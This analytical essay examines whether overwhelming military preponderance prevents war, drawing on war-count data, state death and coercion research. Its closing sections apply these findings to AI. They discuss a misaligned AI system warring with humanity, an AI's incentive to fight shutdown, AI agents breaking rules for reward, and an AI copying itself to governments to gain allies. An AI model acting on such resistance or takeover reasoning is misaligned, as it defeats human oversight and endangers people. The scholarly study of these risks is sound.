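COW lists 163 extra-state wars between 1816 and 2007, compared with 95 interstate wars. The number of extra-state wars depends heavily on how researchers count the dead. The 1982 version of the list had only 51 (Sarkees 2023, *Extra-state Wars (Version 4.0)*). COW later moved or removed 17 of these and added 129 others, and one major reason was a change to the death threshold. The older rule required the recognised state alone to lose 1,000 soldiers a year, so a campaign in which 300 Europeans and 5,000 Africans died did not count. The current rule adds both sides' deaths together.

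Even the longer list leaves out some very one-sided violence. The weaker side meets COW's test of "effective resistance" only if it was organised for fighting from the start or killed at least 5 percent as many people as it lost. If soldiers killed 1,000 members of an unprepared community and lost fewer than 50 of their own, COW would treat the event as a massacre. This definition of war is reasonable, but it excludes some violence because one side was so much stronger.

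COW has no capability scores for the opponents in extra-state wars, but most of these wars were probably fought at ratios well beyond ten to one. If all of them were, they and the 27 interstate wars above that ratio would make 190 lopsided wars, compared with 34 wars below three to one.

A fair rate also needs a count of the years in which states and unrecognised polities could have fought but did not. Using the split of dyad-years assumed for the earlier war rates, pairs below three to one had about 21 wars per 100,000 dyad-years and pairs above ten to one had about 8. The second figure would change as follows:

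| Pair-years added for states and unrecognised polities | Wars per 100,000, above ten to one |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (100 polities, 5 states each, 100 years) | 51 |
| 400,000 (100 polities, 40 states each, 100 years) | 26 |
| 580,000 | 21 |

Lopsided pairs would fight less often than even ones only if researchers added more than about 580,000 pair-years to the data. They could reach that number by pairing every kingdom in Africa and Asia with every recognised state, including states that had no means of getting there. If they paired the kingdoms only with the few states that could send an army, lopsided pairs would fight more often than even ones. However, a study that excluded unreachable opponents would also have to exclude pairs of recognised states that could not reach each other, which would raise the war rates among recognised states as well.

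COW divides extra-state wars into imperial wars, against independent peoples, and colonial wars, against people the state already ruled. Many extra-state wars therefore also fit the question poorly, since a colonial revolt resembles a civil war more than a war between two countries. If only half of the 163 were imperial wars, about 200,000 added pair-years would bring the lopsided rate down to 21. The claim that lopsided pairs fight less is therefore reasonably well supported for recognised states but may be false for independent political communities in general.

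The extra-state list would also be a poor guide to who starts lopsided wars. Sarkees notes that if local people suddenly attack an empire expanding across their region, COW records them as the initiators, even if the empire then conquers them.

Other researchers have approached the problem by changing the list of states. *A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002* (Gleditsch 2004) applied less restrictive membership rules that Gleditsch had developed with Michael Ward, and identified additional interstate wars. Griffiths and Butcher's longer list of states would allow a similar exercise. With either list, a researcher could count the peaceful pairs instead of assuming them, though many of the added states would still lack capability estimates.

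### How often states die

Survival matters more to a weak state than the number of wars it fights. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal treats a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Fazal counted 66 such deaths among 207 states between 1816 and 2000, and classified 50 of them, almost one for every four states, as violent. The deaths include Korea in 1905 and Estonia in 1940, though neither fought an interstate war against the country that absorbed it.

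This can be consistent with a rate of only 8 wars per 100,000 dyad-years, because that rate describes one pair of states in one year, and low risks in many pairs can add up to a serious risk for one state. A weak state that lives alongside 30 much stronger ones for a century has 3,000 dyad-years of exposure. If the risks were independent, its chance of at least one war with them would be about 22 percent.

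With the same assumed split, only 41 more cases, drawn from unrecorded surrenders, would raise the rate for pairs with power ratios above ten to one to that of pairs below three to one. Czechoslovakia, Albania and the three Baltic states are five candidates from a span of sixteen months, though some may not have been that unequal to the state that took them over. Adding surrenders would also change the question from when states fight to when they suffer serious harm, and a fair count would have to include surrenders by states close to parity.

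Some state deaths are already on the war list. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), also by Fazal, counts the occupations that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent deaths, although the United States wanted new governments there rather than land. Adding Fazal's 50 cases to COW's 95 wars would therefore count such cases twice.

Violent state death nearly ceased after 1945. Fazal attributes this largely to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted and the United Nations Charter set down. Most of the dyad-years in Gibler's data come from 1940 or later, so the peaceful record of lopsided pairs mostly reflects a period when few states tried to conquer others outright. If the norm is responsible for that peace, weaker states may have been much less safe under preponderance without it.

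### Land taken without a prior threat

Dan Altman doubts that the norm explains the change. In a 2020 article on conquest since 1945, he argues that the evolution of conquest is a symptom of war's decline, not a cause of it. According to *Dan Altman* (2026), the Dickey Center's notice of his book *Taking Territory*, states that wanted territory before 1945 often began a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war over it.

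Political scientists call such a seizure a fait accompli, because the other side learns of it only after it has happened. In 2017 Altman reported 112 such land grabs between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 cases in which a state obtained territory by coercive threats. An interview published by the US Army War College puts the number of land grabs since 1945 at 65 and describes Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 as the classic example. Ukraine lost about 10,000 square miles of territory, two million inhabitants and most of its navy, with a single Ukrainian casualty.

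In these figures, states that gained land usually seized it rather than threatening weaker states into handing it over. But a seizure can have the same result for the victim as a surrender under threat, and can look the same in the war data. In roughly a third of cases the victim makes no immediate attempt to recover the land. If it does fight, COW has no consistent rule for deciding who started the war. Small and Singer wavered over whether the initiator is the side that occupies undefended territory or the side that tries to drive the occupier out.

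Altman's counts do not show how often the state seizing land was much stronger. Argentina, for example, took the Falkland Islands from Britain, which had more resources overall but few troops nearby. The counts also leave out other concessions. A weak state that refuses to give up land may still concede a great deal, such as military bases, trade privileges or a change of government.

### Why threats by strong states often fail

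Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, examines compellent threats, which demand that the target change what it is doing or give something up. States typically make these threats against considerably weaker opponents, yet the threats often fail, which is evidence against the idea that weak states usually give way.

Sechser's explanation is that a government that gives in may get a reputation for giving in. In the bargaining model, B gives up the whole province to a state a hundred times as strong, because it would lose 1.04 on average by fighting and only 1 by conceding. But if conceding also invites later demands that would lose B another 0.3, B would lose 1.3 in total by conceding and does better to fight.

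The stronger state could still avoid a war by asking for 70 percent of the province, since B's total loss would then be 1.0. Sechser argues that challengers have good reason to anticipate these reputational losses and to offset them with smaller demands or side payments. But military strength contributes to information problems, so a powerful challenger tends to underestimate how much its target would lose by conceding, and then asks for too much.

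The weaker state also needs some reason to think that conceding will prevent further demands. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that coercion requires a credible promise of restraint as well as a credible threat. Greater power makes the threat more believable but the promise less so, unless the strong state is known for restraint. This is a commitment problem, because nothing prevents the strong state from making a larger demand later.

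Soviet policy in 1939 and 1940 allows an unusually close comparison between weak states that gave in and one that fought. Within a few months, the Soviet Union demanded bases or territory from four much weaker neighbours. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed, and within a year they had lost their independence. Finland refused after long negotiations and fought a state with about 76 times its recorded capability. It had to give up roughly a tenth of its territory in March 1940 but remained independent. The war data count the Finnish case as a war and the other three as peaceful, even though those three were the states that lost their independence.

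These four cases show why a weak government might fight against terrible odds, but they are too few to show that resistance is generally worthwhile, and Finland benefited from its terrain and the Soviet army's poor performance. *Coercion, Survival, and War*, a book on confrontations between the United States and weaker states, emphasises the size of the demand instead. *Introduction for Coercion, Survival, and War* argues that a strong state should choose coercion only when it expects the target to give in, but notes that policymakers often mismatch their threats and demands. Some demands are so severe that accepting them would endanger the target's survival.

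Frequent resistance to threats is compatible with frequent concession, because the governments most willing to concede may never receive a threat. Suppose 1,000 weak states each have something that a much stronger state wants:

- 900 give it up quietly when asked.
- 40 give it up after a threat.
- 45 refuse, and the stronger state backs down.
- 15 refuse, and the stronger state goes to war.

Threats fail in 60 percent of these cases, but 94 percent of the weak states give up what they had, and only 1.5 percent fight. Weak states would therefore seem defiant in a study of threats alone and safe in a study of wars alone.

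The figure of 900 is invented and is the hardest to check. Altman's 13 coerced transfers suggest that states rarely surrender territory under threat, though they may quietly comply much more often on matters such as trade or alliances. The 45 cases in which the stronger state backs down also matter because they are peaceful without any loss to the weaker side.

### Peace without a quarrel

Most lopsided pairs of states, such as Germany and Tonga, must be at peace because they have nothing to fight about, since very few pairs share a land border. It would therefore be absurd to treat every peaceful dyad-year as an unrecorded surrender by the weaker state. Defenders of the usual tests can make this point, but it also weakens the original finding, because peace between two states with no quarrel is no evidence that preponderance prevented a war.

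To separate the explanations, researchers would have to start with pairs of states in which one wants something from the other, whether or not it has threatened force. Territorial claims are the easiest to list. For each claim, they would record what the claimant demanded and who held the land at the start and end. Existing dispute data can supply part of this. For example, Gibler and Miller (2023) include minimum and maximum estimates of deaths in each militarized confrontation, which would help identify occupations that met little or no resistance.

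These records would still not distinguish a weak state that is content from one that gives way before anybody makes a demand. Changes in the balance of power could help, because the explanations predict different reactions:

| Why the pair is at peace | If the stronger state loses its advantage | If the weaker state loses a protector |
|---|---|---|
| Contentment: neither wants anything from the other | Little changes | Little changes |
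| Deterrence: the stronger state wants something but fears the cost of taking it | The weaker state keeps what it has | The stronger state makes demands or attacks |
| Submission: the weaker state has given way | The weaker state tries to recover what it lost | The stronger state may demand more |

The Soviet Union and Poland had more than forty years of recorded peace after 1945. Once Moscow would no longer use force to keep communist governments in power, Poland formed a government led by non-communists in 1989, and the Soviet-led alliance dissolved two years later. This suggests that the peace had rested on Polish submission. The evidence is imperfect even in this case, because Soviet intentions changed along with Soviet strength and many Poles had opposed communist rule for domestic reasons. Where no such change has occurred, the best evidence is probably in government archives, which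 may show what officials wanted to do and why they decided against it.

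## What the findings say about a very large AI capability gap

The historical studies compare states with different numbers of people, soldiers and factories. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect a far larger gap to open between whoever controls the most capable AI and everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to completely dominate all others. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) also require that the holder be able to keep that position indefinitely, and they consider it far from clear that AI could provide such an advantage.

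A state could have a very large AI capability lead over other states, or an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend could have such a lead over human institutions. The historical findings depend on conditions that only partly apply to the state and hardly apply to the AI system.

| Condition behind the historical findings | A state far ahead through AI | An AI system against human institutions |
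|---|---|---|
| Comparable units | Both sides have people, armies and industry, but AI has no agreed unit | The AI system has no population or army to count |
| Visible strength | Rivals can see data centres but not what the models can do | Tests measure its abilities poorly, and it may hide them |
| Slow change | The balance could shift within months | The balance could shift within months, and software can copy itself |
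| Costly war | Yes against nuclear-armed states, perhaps not against others | Unclear, since the AI system may have little to lose |
| A loser worth bargaining with | The weaker state still has land, workers and markets | Only while human work or cooperation is useful to it |
| Third parties who may join | Allies and the makers of AI chips | Other AI systems, and governments on either side |

### Extending the curve to a million to one

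The most unequal war in Gibler's table, the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan, had a capability ratio of about 166 to one. If AI gave a state an advantage of a million to one, a researcher could put that ratio into any fitted equation and get a prediction, but the prediction would depend on the form of the equation.

With the logarithm of the ratio and a coefficient of −0.15, the calculation is

ln(1,000,000) − ln(166) = 13.82 − 5.11 = 8.70

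e^(−0.15 × 8.70) = 0.27

so the odds of conflict fall by about 73 percent. With the stronger side's share and Gibler's coefficient of −0.304, the share rises only from 0.994 to 0.999999. The odds are multiplied by e^(−0.304 × 0.006), or 0.998, and hardly change.

The value of −0.15 is only an illustration, and these two equations also disagree at ordinary ratios. But equations that agree at ordinary ratios have the same problem. A coefficient of −0.054 on the logarithm matches Gibler's estimate exactly at parity and at ten to one:

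| Capability ratio | Odds compared with parity, using the share | Odds compared with parity, using the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

Under the share equation, a government facing a hundredfold advantage is already about as deterred as it can be, whereas with the logarithm, every further tenfold increase matters as much as the first. A balance-of-power theorist might add that the stronger state eventually stands to lose so little by attacking that the risk of war rises again.

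King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, explain why a better-fitting equation would not settle the matter. Two equations can fit the available data about equally well and still disagree elsewhere. King and Zeng prove that the room for disagreement grows with distance:

difference between the two predictions ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × distance from the data

where L₁ and L₂ are limits on how steep the two equations can be. The usual margins of error give too little warning, because researchers calculate them on the assumption that their equation is correct.

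Their test is whether a case lies inside the "convex hull" of the data. With one variable, the hull is the range between the lowest and highest recorded values. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points on a graph. A prediction outside the hull is an extrapolation, and it generally depends more on the choice of equation than a prediction inside the hull does.

An unusual combination of ordinary values can also fall outside the hull. King and Zeng give the example of Canada becoming an autocracy in 1996. Their data include many autocracies, but none resembled Canada closely enough in other respects. Poland becoming an autocracy in 1990 falls inside the hull. King and Zeng also examined changes that political scientists had been drawing conclusions about for decades. They imagined every autocracy in the data becoming a full democracy and every full democracy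 becoming an autocracy, and 71.6 percent of these cases required extrapolation.

A million-to-one lead over a large state resembles the Canadian case. Ratios of around half a million occur between a great power and a country of 10,000 people, but no recorded pair comes close to combining a ratio of a million with a large weaker state. The stronger state's CINC score equals the weaker state's score multiplied by the ratio, and it cannot exceed 1. If the weaker state had a score of 0.1, a ratio of a million would require the stronger state to have a score of 100,000.

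King and Zeng also measure how far a case is from each observation. They divide the difference on each variable by that variable's range in the data, then average the results. Suppose that the ratios and the weaker states' scores each span a factor of a million, and that the researcher uses the logarithms of both. The imagined pair is then 0.5 away from two equal superpowers, which match it in the weaker state's size but have a ratio at the opposite end of the range. It is also 0.5 away from a great power and a tiny island state, which match it in ratio but not in the weaker state's size. In King and Zeng's own example, observations more than about 0.12 away offered little evidence about a case.

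Whether a very large AI capability gap looks unusual next to past cases depends on which variables the researcher chooses. If the researcher measures only the stronger side's share of the pair's combined capabilities, a million-to-one pair is about a millionth away from the highest recorded values and looks quite ordinary. The researcher still has to decide whether a state with powerful AI facing China is comparable to the United States facing Tonga.

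Changing the variables would not make the findings apply to an AI system, because none of the dyad-years includes one. CINC would also give absurd results. An AI system that controlled all the world's steel, energy and military spending, but had no people or soldiers, would score 0.5. All human states together would also score 0.5, so the two sides would be rated as equally powerful.

### From a lead in AI to power over other states

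A state's lead in AI threatens other states only if it can turn that lead into something it can use against them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think this could happen through a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If this made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who considers it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

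Neither a lead measured in months nor scores on AI tests give the ratio of two states' capabilities. If one state's best model answers 90 percent of a test's questions and another's answers 45 percent, that does not make the first state twice as powerful. The second state may reach 90 percent six months later, so the first would have to use its lead quickly or keep extending it. Some analysts doubt that it could do either, because a rival could steal the technology.

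Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents without disabling their nuclear weapons, perhaps by using a cyberweapon to destroy critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation, for instance by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or shooting down every missile.

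Fearon doubts that AI will give any state a strategic monopoly. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he points out that North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A state facing perfect missile defences could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance. For a disarming first strike to succeed, an enormous number of things would have to go right on the first attempt, with no chance to test the whole plan.

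Fearon also argues that factories, armies and governments still have to put clever ideas into practice. Suppose a new weapon takes two years to design, and building it in quantity and training people to use it takes another eight. Even an AI system that designed the weapon a million times faster would only cut the total from ten years to about eight, unless it also sped up the building and training.

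Slow construction can hurt the defender too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. If a rival's AI found a weakness in the design, the navy could not replace the submarines within months. Long building times therefore protect a state only from attackers who need new hardware rather than just new software.

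Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, partly because nobody can define what it could do. They argue that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. This is a fair point, but the size of the risk remains unknown. Fearon's argument is strongest against the claim that a state could quickly disarm a nuclear rival using AI systems that still depend on human factories and institutions.

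His argument is less reassuring for the great majority of states, which have no nuclear weapons. Dominance below the nuclear level might be enough to control them. The surrenders of Czechoslovakia in 1939 and the Baltic states in 1940 are probably a better guide to the danger they face than the rate of recorded wars.

Existing data might not show such a change. A state with a fifth of the world's people gets a CINC score of at least 0.033 from its population alone. Even if its opponent held everything else in the world, the ratio of their scores would be only 29 to one. A researcher who relied on CINC could therefore classify a state as moderately outmatched when it had no means of defending itself.

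### While the gap is opening

The historical evidence about changes in power may apply to AI better than the evidence about preponderance. In Houweling and Siccama's data, pairs of states in which one overtook the other went to war about twice as often as other pairs. In Powell's model, a fast shift in power can cause a war even when the declining state is still well ahead. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage next year has a reason to attack now, whatever their relative power is today.

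A large gap may also fail to keep the peace if the weaker side cannot see it. In the earlier bargaining example, a twofold disagreement about relative strength prevented a settlement at parity but not at 100 to one. With AI, the disagreement could be as large as the gap. Suppose A puts its chance of winning a war at nearly 1 because of its AI, while B looks at the two armies, sees parity, and puts A's chance at 0.5. Then no settlement satisfies both unless their combined costs of war exceed half the value of the prize.

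Rendall and colleagues think this kind of disagreement is likely, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had broken into its computer systems. A demonstration could correct the error but might also show the opponent which weakness to repair.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond with sabotage, and argue that the threat could keep the peace. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain a strategic monopoly would expect its rivals to disable the project, first by spying and covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. They cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

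*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at the policy research organisation RAND, argues that this threat is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence but warns that it could become unstable. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain.

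Researchers differ widely on how likely a preventive attack is. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, provides a framework of the variables that create pressure for one. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of the range of estimates and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that attacking a nuclear-armed rival is dangerous. However, they think an attack becomes much more likely if one state can see that its rival's AI is improving explosively.

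Patell and Guest break the fear behind a preventive attack into three beliefs: that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the rival is on track to get one, and that the rival would use it to destroy other states' independence. Suppose that a government gives each belief an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are. It then sees a 51 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of losing its independence if it waits. Suppose also that an attack would stop the rival's project half the time but carry a 10 percent risk of a nuclear war, which the government considers equally bad. The risk of disaster if it attacks is

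0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.33

so the government attacks. With these numbers, attacking is better whenever the risk from waiting exceeds about 18 percent. If the rival could reduce only the third probability, from 80 to 25 percent, the risk from waiting would fall to 16 percent and the government would hold back. This fits Patell and Guest's argument that a leading state might prevent a war without completely convincing its rivals of its good intentions.

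Inspections could provide some of this reassurance, as Debs and Monteiro's work on hidden military investments suggests, but they might also reveal that a rival is about to succeed. In the formal model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), verification slows the race during development but adds instability near the end. In the same model, sharing enough of the winner's gains removes the winner-takes-all prize that drives both sides to deploy dangerous systems too early.

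In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States focus on avoiding disaster during the transition, whether or not it wins the race. They recommend making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. Resilience could reduce the temptation to attack, since a state gains little by bombing a project that would soon recover. It would also weaken deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, which requires both projects to stay vulnerable.

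### What the weaker states could expect afterwards

If one state did gain an overwhelming lead, there might be no wars. A million-to-one advantage could reduce the odds of war by 73 percent, or by far more, because weaker states would stop resisting. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a strategic monopoly as leaving rivals' fate "subject to its will".

The weaker states would have to rely on the leader's promises. Patell and Guest explain why such promises are hard to believe. A government can stake its reputation on a public commitment, but this only works if the damage from breaking it would outweigh the gain. If the loss of reputation is worth 10 and domination is worth 1,000, even a government that planned to break its promise would be willing to make it. The leader's intentions could also change, because new people come to power or because dominance makes those already in power more ambitious.

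Alternatively, the leading state could make it difficult or impossible for itself to dominate others while it still has an interest in reassuring them. For example, it could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how its AI systems behave. Rivals would need a way to check that the specifications were real and that the leader could not secretly rewrite them. Patell and Guest consider their more effective mechanisms speculative, partly because they depend on technology that does not yet exist.

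Weaker states would keep some bargaining power as long as the leader needed something from them. Making advanced AI chips currently depends on companies in several countries, including TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. In any contest, these countries could act as third parties by withholding supplies or joining a coalition, as European states did against Napoleon. Their position would weaken if the leader learned to make everything at home. A weak state with nothing to offer would depend on the leader's goodwill or lack of interest, as many small states already do, but there might be no rival great power left to protect it.

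### An AI system acting against human institutions

The historical war rates are not direct evidence about an AI system, but some of the reasoning behind them may apply. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) uses Fearon's bargaining model to examine AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with humanity's. It argues that war is relatively likely because the conditions that let states reach settlements may be missing.

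The two sides would find it hard to agree on who would win. Nobody can translate a score on an AI test into a chance of military victory, and humans and AI systems have never fought a war that could serve as a guide. Biological weapons could devastate humans without harming software. Humans might also be overconfident, since many find it hard to imagine a tool becoming an opponent.

Goldstein also expects fast shifts in power, because developers keep adding computing power and AI systems can help improve themselves. Some compromises would cause such a shift. If an AI system agreed to let humans switch it off, the agreement would weaken it, and if humans agreed to let it improve itself, they would soon face a stronger opponent. Goldstein compares this to Fearon's example of the dispute over the Golan Heights, in which whoever gave up the territory would have been weaker in the next negotiation.

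Even if a war began, the two sides might want to limit it. Human governments have often relied on obvious dividing lines, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI system may have no territory or civilians, so these lines would mean little to it. Goldstein illustrates the difficulty with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war:

| | The other side fights a limited war | The other side fights a total war |
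|---|---|---|
| Fight a limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The entries are one side's payoffs. If q is the chance that the other side limits itself, restraint has an expected payoff of 0.4q and total war has one of 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q). Restraint is better only if q is above 0.5. Both sides would prefer a limited war, but each will limit itself only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

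*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar problem that arises before any fighting starts. Human authorities choose whether to trust an AI system or strike first, and the AI system chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Either peace or mutual attack can be stable if both sides expect it. The prospect of being shut down could give the AI system a reason to fight.

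AI systems would not need a government of their own to fight together. Goldstein suggests that they could pool money through cryptocurrencies, or disrupt a human government without close coordination, as guerrillas do. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But breaking rules for a reward is not necessarily an attempt to gain power over human institutions.

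Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Under current law, a company can shut down or retrain an AI system whose goals differ from the company's. The AI system therefore has a reason to resist, and humans have a reason to act before it can. Salib and Goldstein argue that many small, enforceable trades would give both sides something to lose from a war, while a mere promise not to shut the system down would not be credible.

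The trades could continue even if the AI system were better than humans at everything. Suppose that in an hour it can either do 100 units of research or maintain 10 servers, while a person can do 1 unit of research or maintain 1 server. The AI system gives up 10 units of research for each server it maintains, so if it pays a person the equivalent of 5 units to maintain one instead, both gain. If the AI system became twice as good at research, it would give up 20 units per server, and human help would be worth even more to it.

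The argument fails if keeping humans alive uses resources that are worth more to the AI system than human work. Suppose the energy one person needs would let the system do 15 more units of research, while that person's work maintaining servers saves it only 10. The system would then do better to take the energy. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this possibility. They also accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI system would have no reason to cooperate, because it could attack with almost no losses and would not need to trade.

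Even a large range of possible settlements may offer humans little. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources. If the AI system were almost certain to win, it could expect about 80 percent of resources from a war, and humans could expect almost nothing. Both would choose any settlement that gave humans between nothing and 20 percent over war. If the war destroyed 0.01 percent, humans could expect at most 0.01 percent from a settlement.

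Goldstein therefore limits the bargaining model to AI systems of roughly human-level power, and compares conflict with far more powerful systems to a person stepping on an anthill. A commenter on the forum post that introduced the paper, *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, objects that those systems are the ones to worry about, and compares them to a hurricane, which people cannot negotiate with. The two positions concern different stages of AI development. Agreements made while AI systems have roughly human-level power could matter if that period is long, but humans may have little time to make any if it lasts only weeks.

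Human institutions could also lose control without a war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people could gradually hand over more decisions to automated systems until they can no longer do without them. In a contest with its developer, an AI system might find human allies. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send copies of itself to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. The contest could then become one between states.
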